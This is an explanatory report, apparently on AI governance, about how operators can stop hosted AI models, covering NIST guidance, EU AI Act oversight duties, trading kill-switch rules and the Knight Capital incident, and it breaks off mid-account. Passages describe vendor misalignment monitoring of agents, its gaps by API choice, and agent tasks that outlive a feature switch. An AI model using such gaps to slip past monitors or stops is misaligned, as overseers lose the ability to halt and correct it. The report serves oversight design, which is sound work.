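# Who can stop a hosted frontier AI model: named authority, tested stop functions and notice of vendor changes

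## The three requirements and what an operator of a hosted model controls

A hosted AI model runs on its supplier's computers. Customers send it requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for messages between programs. Businesses use most of the strongest models of 2026 this way, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-6 family and Google's Gemini. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on one of these models writes the surrounding software, connects the model to its records, and is accountable to customers and regulators for the results. But the bank has no copy of the model, and the supplier can change or withdraw it.

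The operator is the organisation that runs a service built on a model and is responsible for the service's effects. The vendor supplies the model over the network, and the developer trained it. When a bank buys access to GPT-6 directly from OpenAI, OpenAI is both vendor and developer. If the bank buys access to Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon is the vendor and Anthropic is the developer.

Lawmakers, standards bodies and the people who draft contracts increasingly ask operators for three things:

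1. A named person or role with halt authority, meaning the power, given in advance, to stop the system without anyone's further approval. (European Union law also includes a stop-button duty for high-risk systems.)
2. A stop function, meaning the technical means of halting the system, which the operator tests regularly in planned exercises called stop drills.
3. Notice from the vendor when it changes how the model behaves.

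The three requirements are ordinary ones for a firm that owns its machinery. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who describes a factory kill switch as one big switch that shuts off all the machines. The factory owner has the switch, the machines and the staff who decide when to use it. With a hosted model, these belong to at least two companies. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that whoever controls the servers can stop a model quite simply, by cutting their power or their network connection. This is true but of little help to a bank whose model runs on another company's servers. The question is therefore whether an operator can meet the three requirements for a model it does not own.

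### NIST's MANAGE 2.4

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under item MANAGE 2.4, organizations should have working mechanisms and ensure that "responsibilities are assigned and understood, to supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or outcomes do not fit their intended use. To meet this item, an organization needs both a way to stop the system and a person with permission to use it.

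NIST's companion Playbook, which myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4* reproduces, explains "superseding" as bypassing, and allows for switching off a model, a component or the entire system. Bypassing matters for hosted models because a bank can bypass a model it cannot deactivate. NIST also suggests thresholds that trigger a shutdown, backup systems that keep the business going, and a written record of who has delegated which authority to whom.

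NIST's guidance is weaker on testing. The Playbook advises reviewing bypass procedures regularly, but reviewing a procedure is very different from carrying it out. MEASURE 2.6 comes closer to a test of the stop function. It covers regular safety evaluation, including whether the system "can fail safely", and metrics that reflect response times when it fails. For vendor changes, GOVERN 6.2 calls for contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party systems, and MANAGE 3.1 calls for regular monitoring of third-party resources. Both leave the work to the operator, and no item in the Core calls for the vendor to warn its customers before it changes a model.

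NIST describes the framework as "intended to be voluntary", so a bank does not break the law merely by ignoring MANAGE 2.4. Secure Controls Framework's *Responsibility To Supersede, Deactivate and/or Disengage AI & Autonomous Technologies* (2026), one entry in a catalogue of 1,534 controls, repeats MANAGE 2.4 almost word for word and adds that the organisation should define its criteria for switching a system off.

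NIST is also rewriting the framework. It explains in a note added to its *Executive Summary* (2023) that the White House told it, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. None of these topics appears in MANAGE 2.4. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 ("SI" for super intelligence).

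### A refund agent and the layers beneath it

A hypothetical bank uses an AI agent to handle complaints about fees and card charges. The agent has the standard parts listed in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents*: a model, tools (outside functions through which it acts) and instructions. It runs on a hosted model and issues 40 refunds a minute.

Suppose a customer types that the bank charged an overdraft fee twice. The bank's application adds its own instructions and the customer's recent transactions, then sends the text to the vendor's API with a key that identifies the bank's account. On the vendor's side, a router directs the request to a machine, safety classifiers (programs that look for forbidden or dangerous content) check it, and the model generates an output. The output may be a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a short structured message that names a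 function, say `issue_refund`, with an account number and an amount.

The tool call goes back to the bank, but no money moves until the bank's software reads the call and passes it to the payments system with a credential that system accepts. The refund then goes out, and the software returns the result to the model, which writes the customer a confirmation.

The vendor produces text, and the bank's own software turns some of that text into payments. This division determines most of what the bank can do in an emergency.

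A bank that buys a model through a separate host has to work out which company can fix or stop what. Amazon and Google both sell access to Claude, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records that OpenAI's models became available on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, on 1 June 2026. The model's name is only a partial guide. On Bedrock, Claude Opus 5 carries the prefix `anthropic.`, while in a second Amazon offering, Claude Platform on AWS, model names are identical to Anthropic's own, according to AWS's *Available models*. Anthropic states that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform. The same model can still reach the bank by different paths because, according to Anthropic, Amazon and Google offer both regional endpoints, which keep data within a chosen region, and global ones, which route requests to wherever there is capacity.

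The vendor can also take over layers that the operator used to control. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI released a public beta of its Agents API, in which OpenAI manages the agent's sessions and their recovery after failures, and can supply the sandbox (an isolated computer) where the agent works. A bank that builds its refund agent on this API has moved the running process off its own systems. It probably did so for convenience, long before anyone considered how to stop the agent.

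### Where the service can stop

| Stop point | Who can use it | What it leaves running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block outputs | The operator in its application; the vendor through its safety systems | The agent, and any tool call that bypasses the block |
| Switch off the feature | The operator | Open sessions and scheduled tasks, unless the switch also covers them |
| Revoke the payments credential | The operator | The model, its conversations and its other tools |
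| Revoke the API key | The operator, through the vendor's systems | Services on other keys; refunds already submitted |
| End the agent processes | Whoever runs them | Payments already submitted; tasks set to start later |
| Close the vendor account | The operator, under its contract | The bank's own software and its payment queue |
| Withdraw the model | The vendor or the developer | The bank's own software, including any automatic switch to another model |

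Blocking outputs is easy to get wrong, though it looks like the gentlest option. In OpenAI's agent-building software, output checks run only on the last agent in a workflow, after it has produced its output. A check on the refund agent might catch a rude message to the customer, but the refund tool would already have run. The bank needs tool checks here, because they run on every call to the tool and can reject it before it executes. OpenAI also describes a way to pause a run until a person approves a sensitive action, such as cancelling a customer's order. Nobody can properly consider 40 refunds a minute, but a bank could reserve the pause for large ones.

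A feature switch stops new customers from starting conversations. Whether it also ends conversations already under way depends on how the bank's engineers wrote it. Since 23 October 2026, an agent in OpenAI's Agents API can schedule its own follow-up tasks if the operator enables that tool, and a switch on the bank's website does not stop those tasks.

Revoking credentials can mean revoking the API key, which lets the bank's application reach the model, or the payments credential, which lets the application move money. If wrong refunds are going out, the payments credential is the one to revoke, because no new refund can be issued without it, whatever the model generates. The bank can do this without outside help. The model will keep running, and its replies may still include promises of refunds that never arrive, so the bank still has to deal with the conversations.

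Some vendor controls look like an emergency stop but do not work as one. According to OpenAI, administrators have been able to disable the creation of new API keys since 15 September 2026, but existing keys are unaffected, so the setting does not cut off current access in a crisis. Expiry dates on project keys, available since 10 September, help only if someone set them when creating the key. Hard spending limits, available since July, do cut off requests, but only once the month's tracked spending reaches the cap. An operator can also change the tools in a running Agents API session. Changes to the bank's own functions take effect at the next model call, and changes to OpenAI's built-in tools by the next turn, so a tool call that the model has already made is not affected.

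Ending the agent's processes is straightforward on the bank's own servers. On the vendor's servers, the bank sends an instruction and depends on the vendor's systems to carry it out. Even OpenAI's alerts about its own safety stops don't confirm that an agent has stopped. When its monitoring flags an agent, the alert includes a field named `request_paused`, which shows whether the system registered a block. OpenAI's documentation says this "does not confirm that response execution stopped."

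That monitoring is also a stop point, and the vendor controls it. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to check agents' work for signs of misalignment while they run. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that what the system can do depends on how the operator sends requests. It can block further execution if requests go through the Responses API (OpenAI's main interface for agents) and carry the conversation forward with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction. If Responses API requests use none of these, the system can send alerts but does not stop the conversation automatically. It does not cover requests through the older Chat Completions API. An engineer at the bank who is thinking only about speed and cost may therefore decide whether the vendor can halt the refund agent.

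According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution*, the API returns an error after such a stop and the conversation cannot resume. OpenAI suggests that operators consider having somebody review what the agent did. For the bank, that would mean checking whether the refund went through before the conversation ended and whether the customer knows. A stop is complete only when the system reaches a safe state, with unfinished actions completed, cancelled or handed to people. Only the bank has the payment records needed to bring the system to that state. OpenAI also warns that its monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and tells operators to keep their own safeguards.

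Closing the vendor account shuts down every other service the bank runs on that account, and a refund already in the payment queue still goes out.

Withdrawal by the vendor is an even blunter way to stop a model, and the vendor ordinarily chooses the date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that users of three names for older image models received notice on 2 June 2026 that the names would be removed on 1 December. Withdrawal may also fail to stop the refunds. Many operators prepare a fallback, meaning a manual process, simpler software or another model that takes over after a stop. If the bank's fallback is a second model that takes over automatically, refunds continue under a model that may have been tested much less on them.

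In a large bank, the payments department probably holds one credential, the web team the feature switch, IT the API key, and procurement the contract. Giving a head of AI written authority to stop the system achieves little if the payments department will not act on that person's call at night. Eran Kahana, a fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill switch is "an ecosystem of actions", and that companies without the right policies "have no prayer". Vermeer thinks that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, the incentives work against using it, because a shutdown harms a company's operations and competitive position. That problem is harder to fix with a policy. A person given halt authority in advance does not need to ask permission, but still has to answer for a stop that proves unnecessary.

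### Snapshots, aliases and changes under the same name

The bank can build most of its stop function itself, but it depends on the vendor for notice of changes to the model because it sees only the model's name and outputs.

Vendors offer models under snapshot names and aliases. A snapshot is a model version that the vendor says it will keep fixed, and its name traditionally includes a date. An alias is a name that the vendor may point to a newer version. Google Cloud offers auto-updated aliases for Gemini that move to the latest stable model as soon as it is available. OpenAI's `chat-latest` follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it three times between the end of June and early October 2026, and recommends other models for production use. A bank that runs its refund agent on an alias accepts model changes before seeing them.

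Nobody can reliably tell from a model's name whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias that can move to a newer one. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation, and calls the belief that the dateless names still move "a common misconception". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version so that "performance and behavior remain consistent", but its list of snapshots and aliases contains only one name, the undated `gpt-6-astra`.

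Even when a model's name refers to a true snapshot, the vendor could change at least six things without changing the name.

The weights are the numbers that training produces, and people usually mean the weights when they say "the model". Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, and releases any new version under a new ID.

The system prompt is the standing instructions that precede a conversation. An operator using an API normally writes its own, but the vendor's software assembles the final text sent to the model and could add to the prompt or format it differently. *OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior*, a post by AI safety researchers, describes models that gave different answers when requests went through the Responses API instead of Chat Completions. The researchers had set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, and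 the same differences appeared every time, so chance does not explain them. They think the newer API encodes prompts differently, but say that only OpenAI knows. The models were specially fine-tuned, and while one showed a strong effect, others differed only on particular prompts. The post is therefore evidence that the choice of API can affect a model's answers, but only weak evidence of how large the effect would be for a typical bank.

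Safety filters around the model can block a request or an answer. A stricter filter might reject complaints that describe a fraud in detail, and the bank would see its refund agent turning away fraud victims.

Routing determines which machine, region or version of a model handles a request. For example, OpenAI routes requests for the alias `gpt-5.6` to `gpt-5.6-sol`, the most capable of three variants.

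Numerical precision is the number of digits computers use to store and multiply the model's weights. Using fewer digits saves memory and time but slightly changes the model's calculations. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, that small change can alter which one the model picks, and the rest of the text builds on that word. Anthropic does not specify whether its promise about "configuration" covers precision.

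Serving software is the rest of the code that runs the model. It groups requests, stores repeated text, converts images into a form the model can use, and picks each next word from the model's probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 3 February 2026 records that GPT-5.2 had become about 40% faster with no change to its weights.

Anthropic acknowledges that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while a model's weights stay fixed, and that updates to them occasionally produce "minor differences in observable behavior". It says that if a customer notices a previously stable model behaving differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

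OpenAI once made a stronger promise about pinned models. *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on its developer forum, quotes a 2023 statement that each pinned model is stable, "meaning that we won't make changes that impact the outputs". That promise never covered changes from one snapshot to the next. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's API reference, hosted by Apidog, classes changes in model behaviour between snapshots as backwards-compatible, meaning they should not break a customer's software. It advises customers to pin a version and run evaluations, which are sets of test cases with known good answers.

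Pinning would not have helped in September 2026, when OpenAI changed two models without changing their names. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the 22nd, and on the 25th it reported in its changelog that it had already fixed a bug in how both models received images. The bug had degraded image understanding, so the fix was an improvement, but OpenAI recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. If the refund agent had been reading photographed receipts with GPT-6 Sol that week, the bank's test results from the 24th would have been out of date by the 25th, and the agent would have kept issuing refunds while the bank's staff repeated the tests.

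## The EU AI Act: an overseer with authority and a stop button

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires several things that NIST only recommends, with fines for companies that don't comply. Its duties depend on what a system is for. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or such a product itself, or if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas that include education, law enforcement and employment. The bank's refund agent is probably not high-risk, because handling complaints about card charges is not on the list. The Act would then not require the bank to give the agent a stop button.

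Screening job applications is on the list, as the European Commission confirms in its questions and answers on the Act. A hypothetical retailer receives 2,000 applications for shop jobs in a month. Its screening tool sends each CV and the job description to a hosted model, which returns a score and a reason. The tool ranks the candidates, recruiters read the top 100, and everybody else gets a rejection email.

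The duty to build a stop into such a tool does not apply yet. It was due in August 2026, but the technical standards were late, and the EU postponed it in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules for Annex III uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market when its rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A retailer that launches its tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without a compliant stop.

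### The stop, the overseer and the duty to suspend

The Omnibus did not change the three central duties, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, so each company must define its own. Suppose the retailer's overseer stops the tool after it has scored 700 of the 2,000 CVs, while 600 rejection emails are waiting in a queue. Those emails could still go out after the software stops, so a safe state would presumably mean that they stay unsent and the remaining CVs go to recruiters. Under Article 14(4)(d), overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, which the retailer's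 overseer would need to do for candidates the tool had already turned down.

Overseers must have these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14(3) lets the provider either build an oversight measure into the system or identify one for the deployer to carry out. A software firm might therefore meet part of the duty by giving the deployer a page of instructions for disconnecting the tool from the applicant database.

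Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons (human beings, not companies) who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 26(3) lets deployers decide how to organise this.

Article 26(5) requires the retailer to monitor the tool in line with the provider's instructions and, in some cases, to stop using it. If the retailer has reason to think that the tool, used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay, and suspend use. The Act sets no time limit for the suspension, though a court might well infer one. If use of the tool has already breached EU law that protects fundamental rights, for example by discriminating against applicants, that is a serious incident, and the retailer must report it immediately,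 to the provider first.

Article 20 places a similar duty on the provider, which must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall its system and inform deployers if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules. Either company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

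### Who has to design the stop

Under Article 3, a provider develops or commissions an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act uses "operator" more broadly than usual, to include importers and distributors. In the Commission's example, the developer of a CV-screening tool is the provider, and a bank using it is the deployer. If the retailer buys a finished tool from a software firm, the firm designs the stop function and the retailer provides the person who operates it.

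Many companies will build their own tool instead, since a hosted model makes this easy. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a case almost identical to the retailer's. A company licenses a general-purpose AI system and uses it through an API. It sends a job description and a batch of CVs in a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c), which applies to anyone who changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk. A prompt template and a new purpose are enough to make the company a provider, even if it doesn't retrain or alter the model.

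A developer in the personnel department could write such a tool in an afternoon and make the retailer responsible for all of a provider's duties. These include risk management, technical documentation, logs, a quality management system and a stop function. The retailer would also have to complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements.

Like the bank with its refund agent, the retailer can build the stop into its own software, unless it runs the tool on the vendor's servers. Article 14 allows this because it applies to the AI system, which here is the retailer's whole tool and not the model behind it.

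The boundary between deployer and provider is less clear when a company builds nothing itself. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. Recruiters still rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons. It is uncertain whether this makes the company a provider, and a low threshold would make many employers providers without their noticing.

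On 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect them to influence regulators, although they are not strictly binding. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not change a system's classification under the draft. The retailer's tool therefore stays high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision.

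### A name and a test

Article 26(2) requires the retailer to assign oversight to people but not to record their names, so a rota of shift managers would probably do. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities, and Article 12(3)(d) requires the system's logs to identify those two people. The Act has no equivalent rule for hiring tools. The closest requirement to a written delegation is the accountability framework in Article 17(1)(m), which sets out the responsibilities of management and staff, but it binds providers, not deployers. Still, an inspector who asks how the retailer complies with Article 26(2) will probably expect a document with names.

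The Act does not define "authority" either. Melanie Fink's chapter on Article 14, as summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026), treats authority as one of three markers of effective oversight. The other two are the overseer's understanding of the system and the overseer's working environment. An overseer who has to call the head of personnel before pressing the button arguably lacks authority in this sense. But no article gives the overseer the right to act without approval, so the Act does not require full halt authority. The retailer can easily grant that right itself in a one-page delegation.

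The rules on testing are weaker. Under Article 9(8), providers must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The tests must show that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, which include the stop, so a provider should have to test it at least once. Article 17(1)(d) also requires the provider to document its test procedures and how often it will carry them out, but the provider chooses the frequency. Deployers have no duty to test anything, so a retailer that bought its tool could go for years without testing the stop.

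A provider could write regular stop drills into the instructions for use, for example one every three months. The drills would then arguably bind every customer, because Article 13(3)(e) requires the instructions to describe necessary maintenance and its frequency, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions. But few software firms will volunteer to give their customers extra work, so customers may have to ask for the drills.

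Even a regular drill would leave out the hardest part to test, which is whether a tired recruiter will notice that a tool should be stopped. An engineer can measure how long the tool takes to halt, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 paper on Article 14, argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily deal with a requirement for effective human oversight.

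### Overseers who do not step in

Automation bias is the human tendency to rely too much on automated systems. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of resulting error. In an error of omission, the overseer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, the overseer follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. According to HumanXAI (2026), a website on human oversight, Fink points to empirical evidence that cognitive limits and automation bias significantly weaken oversight, and warns against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer.

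The retailer's tool is prone to errors of omission because recruiters see only the top 100 of 2,000 applicants, and never see a well-qualified applicant ranked 1,400th. If the model marked down everyone with a career break, every name on the shortlist might still look like a sensible choice. The fault would show up only in figures for all 2,000 applicants, so a recruiter who reads the shortlist conscientiously would have no reason to press the stop button.

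The Act addresses over-reliance mainly through awareness. Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware that they may over-rely on it, and Article 26(2) requires deployers to add training and support. This is a weak remedy, because a recruiter who understands automation bias still sees only the shortlist.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this awareness requirement would be difficult to enforce. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. This is a good objection, because a software firm can put a warning on the screen, but the retailer decides whether a recruiter has two minutes for each CV or ten seconds. The Omnibus has not helped, because it softened the general duty to train staff in Article 4. Companies must take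 measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

Some critics would rely less on individual overseers. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a proposal by a researcher named Green for institutional oversight, in which an institution has to justify and evaluate its use of an AI system and submit it to democratic review and approval. The retailer could borrow the idea of evaluating the system as a whole, though the proposal was probably not written with shop recruitment in mind. It could check each week whether the tool rejects particular groups unusually often, and make the tool pause automatically when a group's rejection rate passes a set limit. The overseer would then have to decide whether to restart the tool, which is easier to get right than noticing, unprompted, that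 it should stop.

### What the model vendor has to disclose

On notice of changes, the Act gives the retailer little.

Article 53(1)(b) already applies. The developer of a general-purpose model must draw up documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, make it available to them and keep it up to date. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policies, its release date and the formats of its inputs and outputs. The list does not include advance warning of changes. A developer that changed its model on Monday and updated the documentation on Tuesday would probably comply. If the retailer has only bought a finished tool, it is not entitled to the documentation.

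The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to help demonstrate compliance, goes slightly further. Signatories promise to update their documentation when a model changes. They also promise to answer requests for information from companies that build on the model, normally within 14 days, but a company has to suspect a change before it can ask about one. The European Union describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" in the recitals to the Omnibus.

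Article 25(4) is more promising. From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk hiring tool and the companies that supply its parts must make a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplies, which removes any doubt that a model vendor must sign one. It also introduced fines for breaches, at the same level as for the other duties. A retailer that builds its own hiring tool could ask for 30 days' notice of any change to the model, the safety filters or the serving software. But the Act does not explicitly require the agreement to include notice, and the retailer would be negotiating with a far larger company. US federal agencies, which have more bargaining power, are trying to get notice through a contract clause.

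The vendor may owe further help under Article 25(2) if the retailer has become a provider by giving the vendor's general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. Under the Omnibus, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Notice of later changes is not on this list either. The vendor can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a vendor that has done this still owes the written agreement under Article 25(4).

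datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, reports that under the Commission's draft, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is insufficient if the company's marketing or examples promote them. If a vendor forbids CV screening in its terms but demonstrates it in a video, regulators could treat the system as high-risk.

Schnurr concludes overall that the Act is "largely silent" on how companies in the chain should notify each other of modifications. He wrote in June 2026, before the EU published the final Omnibus, but the published amendments do not specify this either.

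### When a vendor's update triggers a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system is on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's technical requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

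A vendor's update could qualify. In one of Schnurr's cases, a newer version replaces the general-purpose model underlying a hiring tool and significantly changes the tool's accuracy. The tool's purpose stays the same, so the update qualifies only if it affects compliance. It easily could, because Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. If the retailer declared that its tool agrees with expert recruiters on 90% of CVs and the new model agrees on 82%, the declared figure is no longer correct.

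The answer then depends on what the provider foresaw, which gives providers a reason to write the first assessment broadly. The retailer could plan for new model versions from the start and require, for example, that each one score at least 88% on a fixed set of test CVs, with no large shift in results between men and women. It would then have a good argument that an update was a planned change, but only if the update stayed within these limits. Article 43(4) expressly protects planned changes in systems that continue to learn after release. A model that the vendor replaces does not obviously "continue to learn", so the retailer would be safer relying on the general definition.

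The provider of a hiring tool can carry out a new assessment itself, because Article 43(2) requires no outside body for most Annex III systems, including those for employment. Schnurr also cites the Commission's guide to EU product rules, under which companies need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. The retailer would mostly have to rerun its accuracy and bias tests and update its documents.

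The timing is harder if the retailer uses an alias, because the tool might screen hundreds of people on a new model before anyone there knows that a new assessment is needed. Article 12(2)(a) requires the system to log events that help to identify a substantial modification, but a change made under the same name will not appear in a log of model names.

The Act is also ambiguous about who is responsible for such a change. Under Article 25(1)(b), a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Read literally, this could make a model vendor the provider of every hiring tool that its update substantially altered, including tools it doesn't know about. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended that, and Schnurr notes that a vendor with many API customers may be unable to monitor how they all use its systems. The more natural reading leaves responsibility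 with the company that built the tool.

The Commission still has to issue guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr wants them to exempt routine updates, and suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which the think tank CERRE published his paper, and companies that often update their software would benefit from a lenient rule. The periodic check still makes sense for hosted models, because a series of small updates can change a tool's behaviour a great deal even if none is substantial on its own.

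OpenAI's September 2026 repair of image handling in GPT-6 Sol would be a difficult case under any of these readings. A hiring tool that used the model to read scanned CVs would have started scoring some applicants differently, probably more accurately. The tool's provider would have had to decide afterwards whether the repair was a planned change.

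## Finance: stop rules for trading algorithms and the gap for banks' vendor AI

The AI Act's stop duty starts to apply in December 2027, but trading algorithms in the EU already need a kill switch. Since 3 January 2018, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) has required EU investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel their orders immediately.

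A trading algorithm decides what to buy or sell, or when and where to send an order, without a person approving each order. The order waits at a trading venue, such as a stock exchange, until a matching buyer or seller appears. The order then becomes a trade, which the firm can no longer cancel.

### The EU's kill function

Article 12 of the regulation requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" at every venue it trades on. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. It needs this information to cancel only a faulty algorithm's orders.

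Cancelling orders is only part of a stop, because a faulty algorithm can send new ones and completed trades stay on the firm's books. Article 14 therefore requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and managing its remaining orders and positions. The firm must be able to do this without creating disorderly trading conditions. That requirement comes closer to defining a safe state than anything in the AI Act.

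The regulation is unusually specific about staff responsibilities. Compliance staff must always have direct access to the kill function or be in contact with someone who does. While the firm is sending orders, both the trader in charge and a risk function that does not report to that trader must monitor the algorithm in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of an event. Firms must also periodically test their emergency contact procedures, including outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can be reached in time.

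Every year, the firm's risk managers must assess its algorithms, governance and continuity plans in a validation report. Internal auditors check the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any faults found in the assessment. The firm must also test its continuity plans every year, which must cover the loss of external suppliers.

Article 10 requires a yearly stress test to show that the firm's controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest message volume and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The test must not affect the live trading system, so a firm can comply for years without using its kill function on a real order.

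A firm that buys its trading software remains fully responsible for complying, and needs enough knowledge and documentation to do so. For each material change to the software, it must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. Someone designated by senior management must review a proposed change before it goes live.

A firm that let a hosted model choose its trades and sent the orders automatically would find these rules hard to follow. If the vendor changed the model without notice, the firm could not review the change beforehand or fill in the record afterwards. The Commission was probably not thinking of such suppliers when it adopted the regulation in 2016. Still, on a plain reading, a firm would need its vendor to promise advance notice before it could safely use a hosted model this way.

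### Direct and exclusive control in the United States

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took a different approach in its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010. The rule covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through that access. The Code of Federal Regulations (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires these brokers to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates.

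The rule requires automatic controls that can stop an order before it reaches the market. It does not mention a kill switch or name anyone who may use one. The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A narrow exception lets a broker assign certain regulatory checks to another registered broker by written contract. The broker must review the controls' effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule.

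A broker may buy these controls from another company. But the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says the broker cannot merely rely on what the technology provider tells it, even if the provider is an exchange. The broker must be able to monitor the controls directly, and only the broker may adjust them during the day. These answers are the staff's views, not binding rules. *Market Access Rule*, from the brokers' self-regulatory body FINRA, describes firms that fell short because they did not understand how their vendors' controls worked or let a trading venue set their financial thresholds.

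The SEC's rule is about control of the orders, so a company that uses a hosted model might be able to meet a standard like this even though it has neither direct nor exclusive control over the model. A broker may give a hedge fund access to an exchange without ever seeing the fund's trading program or knowing when the fund rewrites it, but the fund's orders still have to pass through the broker's limits. Similarly, the EU regulation requires a firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a venue to ensure that their orders always pass through controls the firm sets, and to be able to stop the flow of orders.

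The hypothetical bank with a refund agent is in much the same position as that broker. It does not need the vendor's agreement to put its own limits between the model and the payments system, such as $100 per refund, two refunds per customer per month and $100,000 per hour in total.

Limits of this kind catch errors of size, number and repetition much better than they catch bad judgment. If an updated model began granting $35 refunds to customers who were owed nothing, at the usual rate of 40 a minute, the refunds would total $84,000 an hour and the limits would not stop any of them. The bank would also need someone to check a sample of refunds.

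### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a software error that its staff took about 45 minutes to stop. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident, and Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

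The error was in an automated order router called SMARS. It took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the market until it had filled the parent. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function elsewhere in the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

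In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

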